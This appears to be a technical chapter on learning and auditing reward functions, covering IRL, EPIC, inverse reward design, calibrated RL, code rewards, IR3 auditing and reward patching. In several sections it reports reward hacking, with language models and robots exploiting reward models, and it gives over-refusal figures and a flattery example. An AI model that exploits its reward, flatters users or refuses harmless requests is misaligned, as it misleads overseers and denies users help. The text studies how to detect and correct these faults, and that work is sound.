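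This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a designer's preferences about one outcome reveal nothing about their preferences about any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them. The paper also proves a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and $p$ measures how reliably the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, but they assume that all outcomes within a group are reachable in the same environments. A broad group such as "the power stays on" might be reachable in half of all environments even though each exact record is almost never reachable. The requirement would then drop below 5 bits, which excludes almost nothing. The theorem identifies conditions for catastrophe, but whether any real system meets them is still an open question.

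This problem applies to learned objectives as well as hand-written ones, provided that they score outcomes and stay fixed. It therefore applies to an IRL reward that scores states and is used by a powerful planner, but not to behaviour cloning, which scores the actions themselves. This is a difficulty for IRL because the main advantage of a learned reward over a cloned policy is that it can be used to plan new behaviour.

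The paper also shows that cautious optimisation can improve on a harmless default policy. Suppose the agent maximises its objective minus a KL penalty for moving away from that default, which is the same exponential tilt that constrains a generative model. Then, however little information the designer can provide, some objective and some strength of optimisation do better than the default, as long as the default policies aren't all equally good. This agrees with the rise at the start of Gao's curves, but the designer can't use the result to locate the peak.

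### Is a learned guess better than an omission?

If gaps are unavoidable, a designer who can't specify some part of an objective has to choose between leaving it out and learning it imperfectly. The example with $a + b = 10$ suggests that even a poor estimate is worth a lot. Suppose the robot learns a weight $w$ for the missing part and maximises $\sqrt{a} + w\sqrt{b}$. It then chooses $a = 10/(1 + w^2)$, with these results:

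| Learned weight $w$ | $a$ | $b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.2 | 9.62 | 0.38 | 3.72 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |

The starting value was 4, so the robot does no harm as long as the weight is between one third and three. If the weight is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the robot still achieves half of the possible improvement. The better pictures from the adapting parser are consistent with this.

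The table assumes that the learned term measures $b$. Suppose it instead measures something that was merely correlated with $b$ in the training data, as left turns were with schools. The robot can increase that quantity and let $b$ fall to zero, so the true value ends up at 3.16 or lower. The designer is no better off than if she had left $b$ out, and she is less likely to notice the problem because the objective appears to include $b$.

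## How can errors in a learned reward be found and limited?

A learned reward can fit every recorded trip in the first town and still be wrong, for example by penalising left turns when the driver actually dislikes passing schools. To find the mistake, the designer needs something those trips don't provide, such as another reward to compare, someone who knows about the schools to review the reward, or examples of bad behaviour that scores well. If she can't find the mistake, she can still limit the damage by making the taxi more cautious or by not fully maximising the score.

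### Comparing two rewards

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which measures the distance between two rewards without training a policy. Training a policy on each reward and comparing how the policies behave is slow, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward.

Its first step removes potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best policy. It replaces each reward $R$ with

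$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all independent. Substituting a pure shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for $R$ gives exactly zero, so two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.

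Suppose one reward gives −0.834 for each left turn and another gives −0.834 for each school. We compare them on roads that leave the same junction, where the first step only subtracts a constant from each reward. The distance depends entirely on which roads we include:

| Roads in the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a left turn and a school, half have neither | 1 | 0 |
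| All four combinations, equally often | 0 | 0.71 |
| Half have only a left turn, half have only a school | −1 | 1 |

The first row describes the town where the driver made her demonstrations. Two rewards can agree perfectly there and be exact opposites in the next town, so a comparison on the demonstrated roads alone would miss the error. Including random states helps, but EPIC picks the start and end of a transition independently, so its averages include impossible moves, such as going from the station to the airport in one turn. A learned reward can have arbitrary values for those moves.

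EPIC measures the distance between two rewards but doesn't show which is right. In a simulation where the true reward is known, a learned reward's distance from it directly measures the error. If the true reward is unknown, a designer can fit two rewards to the same trips and look for cases where they rank the options differently. At least one reward must be wrong in those cases, so they are good ones to request another demonstration for. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rewards are right, because both may contain the same error.

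### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually checks a reward in a few situations and stops when the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that scores well under the intended reward in the environment she had in mind.

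Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features that a robot produces by optimising the written reward in that environment. The probability that the intended reward has weights $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_i e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi_i}.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The sum runs over all the rewards she could have written, and $\tilde\phi_i$ is the vector of average features that the $i$-th reward would have produced. Every term requires solving a planning problem, so the paper approximates the sum, either with a random sample of rewards or with a method that amounts to running maximum-entropy IRL on $\beta$ imaginary demonstrations with features $\tilde\phi$.

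Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 per minute for a robot taxi in a town without gravel roads. The taxi could not drive on gravel there whatever its reward, so the formula provides no evidence about gravel and leaves the taxi's belief about it unchanged. Under that belief, taking a gravel road could add anything from −5 to 5 to the reward, with an average of 0. In another town, a gravel road takes 10 minutes and a paved road takes 13. A planner that maximises the average reward compares −10 with −13 and takes the gravel road, as it would if it ignored its uncertainty. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward takes the paved road, because the gravel road could yield −15.

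Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. Their training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training but gave different readings for lava. In another, it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The robot that planned for the worst case crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

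The two-sensor test resembles the problem with left turns and schools. The trips in the first town show only that the two weights add up to −0.834. If neither weight is positive, either road in the new town could have a reward as low as −0.834. A cautious planner would choose a third road that avoids both left turns and schools, even if the detour reduces the reward by 0.6. But under either explanation, one of the two shorter roads has no real drawback, so the taxi always loses 0.6 in reward unnecessarily.

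Caution also makes a robot avoid good surprises. In Lavaland, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express "avoid lava".

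### Aiming for a normal score

A language model can exploit a reward model by finding strange answers that score higher than anything a person would write. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, removed the incentive to do so. For each prompt $x$, they score a human demonstration $y_d$ with the reward model and train the language model to match that score:

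$$R_{\text{CfD}}(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

If the demonstration scores 4, answers that score 3 and 5 both earn −1. Answers that alternate between 2 and 6 average 4 but still earn −4 each. This method is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with the reward model's score as the only feature and a separate target for each prompt.

In one test, the model continued Wikipedia passages, and the reward was the average log-probability of the continuation under a frozen language model. Maximising this reward produced repetitive text that averaged −0.19 per token, higher than real Wikipedia text. Calibration brought the average within 1% of the human average. In another test, the model wrote positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. When the model maximised the classifier's score, an AI judge rated the reviews almost completely unnatural. Calibrated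 reviews were about as natural as those from supervised fine-tuning and were more often positive. A KL penalty also worked well on this task, but only after the team had tried several strengths.

The summarisation results show what matching a score leaves out:

| Training | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 76% |
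| Maximise the reward | 5.64 | 95 | 99% |
| Match the reward | 4.17 | 138 | 99% |
| Maximise reward minus a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 99% |
| Match reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% |

Matching the reward alone gave summaries more than three times as long as the human ones. Matching length as a second score fixed this without the need to tune its weight, but someone first had to notice that the summaries were too long. Any property that no score measures can still drift. Maximising the reward didn't hurt the summaries much in this test, so the evidence that calibration prevents over-optimisation comes mainly from the other two tasks.

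The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it penalises an answer for being better than the demonstration. Its reward model also stays fixed, whereas Bou and colleagues later trained a judge alongside the generator.

### Rewards written as code

Errors are easier to spot in a short program than in a neural network. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as Python code:

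1. The language model receives states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and writes several functions that should score the expert states higher.
2. A search program picks one of the better functions, gives the language model the states that this function scores worst, and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this many times and keeps the best functions.
3. On some tasks, a policy then trains on the best function. The states it visits join the bad examples, in case it has found a way to exploit the reward.

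The team tested this on BabyAI, a set of maze tasks with written goals. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the functions reached perfect accuracy on withheld examples. The researchers then trained policies on them and compared the success rates with those of generative adversarial imitation, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task:

| Task | True reward | Adversarial imitation | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
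| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between others | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Many tasks at once | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE clearly needed fewer demonstrations. For both GRACE and the adversarial method, the researchers made learning easier by using only the last state of each demonstration as a good example. A BabyAI level ends when the agent succeeds, so this state shows the completed task.

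Perfect accuracy means only that every expert state scored higher than the bad examples in the data. A reward can meet this standard and still train poor policies. On the matching-door task, policies trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. On the two-door task, an early version of the reward was correct but gave too little intermediate guidance, and the agent got stuck. The fix was to ask the language model for a reward that rises steadily over an expert trajectory.

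Code was less suitable for complicated robots. GRACE's better version scored 6,085 on a simulated four-legged robot, against 5,521 for adversarial imitation with 200 demonstrations, but 5,921 against 6,521 on a simulated humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid. They also trained policies for three tasks in a phone's clock app, such as setting a timer, from at most 12 demonstrations each.

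Readable code makes some mistakes obvious, such as a line that adds points for collisions, but omissions are harder to notice. A line that subtracts 0.834 for each left turn looks sensible, and a reader would have to think of schools herself to notice that it doesn't mention them. The experiments measured accuracy, policy performance and how often the programs reused their own functions, but not how many errors a human reader would catch.

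### Auditing a model after training

Sometimes an auditor can run a finished model but has no access to the reward its developers used. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. As in direct preference optimisation, it assumes that the reward $R$ divided by $\beta$ equals $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model.

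The method needs only sampled answers, not their probabilities. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the tuned model with four from the base model. A reward network $r$, which estimates $R/\beta$, scores all five and has to identify the tuned model's answer. The correct probability for answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

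because the prompt's constant appears in every term and cancels. In the example of the waving people, suppose one picture comes from the base generator and one from the generator constrained at $\alpha = 1$. If one shows two arms and the other none, the two-armed picture is from the constrained generator with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$. Learning that probability gives the difference in score, 2.

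Next, the method uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reward into parts. This is a network that rewrites the activity of the reward network's last layer as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. The reward is linear in that layer, so each feature adds a separate amount to the reward. The auditor then supplies 100 to 500 answers that she knows exploit the reward. The method flags a feature if it adds at least two standard deviations more than normal to the reward of these answers. For example, suppose a feature for padding normally adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it adds 0.5 in the exploiting answers, it is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it.

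Beigi and colleagues tried four corrections. Three retrain the model by reinforcement learning with a reward that omits the flagged features, subtracts them, or limits their average contribution. The fourth generates 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest corrected reward.

The reconstruction was tested on Llama-2-7B models tuned with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 throughout. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original tuned models, so the new and original models behaved similarly.

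The flagged features also helped detect exploiting answers. Given one exploiting answer and one normal answer, the method scored the exploiting one higher 86% to 91% of the time. The paper claims that more than 90% of the answers the method flags are real exploits (its precision). But its table gives precision only as an average over thresholds, which is 0.78 to 0.84.

Subtracting the flagged features worked about as well as any correction. In a test with a separate "gold" reward, it reduced the gap between the model's proxy reward and its gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

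These are large improvements, but Beigi and colleagues knew about every fault in advance and had examples of each: a synthetic case of over-optimisation, long-winded answers and needless refusals. The results therefore show that the method can locate and suppress a known fault. They are much weaker evidence that an auditor could discover a new one, as the researchers acknowledge.

The formula also implies that the reconstructed reward can miss problems already present in the base model. If the base model flatters its users and tuning doesn't change how often it does so, the ratio of probabilities is the same for flattering and honest answers, so the reconstructed reward has no feature for flattery, however serious the problem is. The reward can also miss a goal that affects only answers to prompts outside the auditor's sample. Similarly, agents in CoinRun seemed to pursue the coin until someone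 moved it.

### A separate reward that people can edit

A fault found in an audit is hard to correct if the objective exists only in the weights of a trained policy. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the reward from expert data alone, without running a policy, and keeping it as a separate object. Developers could then inspect it, correct it and reuse it for other models. In their plan, automated attackers search for bad states with high rewards, people review the most important findings, and each correction has to pass tests on behaviour that should stay the same. The paper illustrates this proposal in a toy world but reports no experiments.

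The same researchers have since tested one part of the plan. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add local patches to a learned reward without retraining it. In simplified form, the patched reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = r(s) - \lambda \sum_j \eta_j\, e^{-\|z(s) - c_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_j^2},$$

where $z(s)$ is the reward network's internal description of state $s$, and $c_j$ is the description of a state that someone has marked as bad. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\eta_j$ set the strength of a patch and $\sigma_j$ sets its width. With $\lambda$ and $\eta_j$ equal to 1, a patch subtracts 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.01 at three widths. The program rejects or narrows any patch that lowers the reward of protected demonstration states.

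The main test used five simulated robots, which received the learned reward on top of the ordinary task reward. An automatic check marked highly rewarded states as bad if any measurement fell outside the range in the demonstrations. Patching raised the average score on four of the five robots, although one gain was only 4 points out of about 3,500. The largest gain, from 3,974 to 4,816 on the four-legged Ant, was smaller than the variation between runs without patches.

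Patches can also add rules that the demonstrations don't show. In a simulated corridor with eight walking robots, patches for keeping to the right raised the share of time spent in the correct lane from 50% to 98%. Patches for keeping a distance cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot.

The results were much worse when a rule conflicted with the demonstrations. In another version of Ant, about 78% of the demonstrated states broke at least one rule on speed, tilt or hip movement. The robot could also earn the task reward while breaking the rules. Malomgré and Simoens compared patches with penalties that a program applied by checking the rules at every step:

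| Method | Average score | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strict penalty at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Graduated penalty at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patched robot did its task better but still broke the rules most of the time. The robot with the strict penalty obeyed them mainly by hardly moving. A penalty at every step is therefore the better choice when obedience matters most and a program can check the rule quickly. Patches make more sense when each judgement needs a person or a slow simulation, because the reward can reuse the judgement afterwards. The experiments used only fast automatic checks, so this advantage is untested.

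After editing a reward, the developer also has to retrain any policy that doesn't consult the reward when it acts.
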